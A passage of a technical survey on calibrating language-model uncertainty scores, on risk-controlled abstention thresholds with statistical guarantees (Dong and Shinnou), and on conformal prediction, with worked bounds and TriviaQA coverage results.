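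Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, learns a map from a model's probabilities for phrases to probabilities for the states they describe. In his example, phrases that mean a patient needs urgent care have a combined probability of 0.60, which the map might convert to 0.51. He tested it on financial text and simulations, not on question answering. A map based only on the share of samples that give each answer would still produce the same result for any two questions on which every sample agrees.

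A correction can also fail when conditions change. Althoubi found that a higher probability for the final answer was a sign that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was right when reasoning was off but wrong when reasoning was on, so a correction fitted in one mode would mislead in the other.

### Guarantees that hold for any score

Risk-control methods set the threshold with a statistical guarantee and work with any uncertainty score. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a simple version. The designer fixes K candidate thresholds in advance and runs the system on calibration questions with known answers. For each threshold, the designer counts the answers given, n, and the wrong ones among them, w, and computes an upper limit on the true risk, such as

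w/n + √(ln(K/δ)/(2n))

The system uses the loosest threshold whose limit is no higher than the target. Each limit fails with probability at most δ/K, so the chance that any of the K fails is at most δ. The system's true selective risk is therefore within the target with probability at least 1 − δ. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable and the system declines everything.

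To prove that the risk is at most 5%, with 20 thresholds and δ = 0.05, this formula requires about 1,200 accepted answers with no errors. An exact binomial calculation requires 117.

The guarantee assumes that future questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. It covers the average over all answered questions, so a system that meets a 5% target overall may still be wrong far more often on medical questions. The guarantee also doesn't make a poor uncertainty score useful. In the example above with 300 unanimous answers, ranking by entropy never brings the risk below 20%, so calibration will almost always show that a 10% target is unattainable.

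Dong and Shinnou's experiments on TriviaQA, which used semantic entropy with a target error rate of 5%, show the loss in coverage. Llama 3.1 8B and Vicuna 13B had nearly the same overall error rate, 11.5% and 11.6%, but the system answered 72% of questions with Llama and 57% with Vicuna. The difference presumably comes from how well entropy ranked each model's errors. For Qwen2.5-3B, coverage was 24%, and in a third of the trials no threshold qualified. The theorem's full guarantee doesn't apply to these figures, because Dong and Shinnou tried every observed score as a threshold and did not divide δ by K. In the one trial out of 100 that found a threshold for Vicuna 7B, the error rate on the test questions was 5.7%.

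Conformal prediction, a related method, returns a set of answers to each question so that a chosen share of the sets, such as 90%, contain the right answer. Chen, Da and colleagues suggest comparing uncertainty scores by the size of the sets they need. If a score assigns low uncertainty to confident errors, the sets must include many more candidates to reach 90%, and in the extreme case they become too large to be useful.
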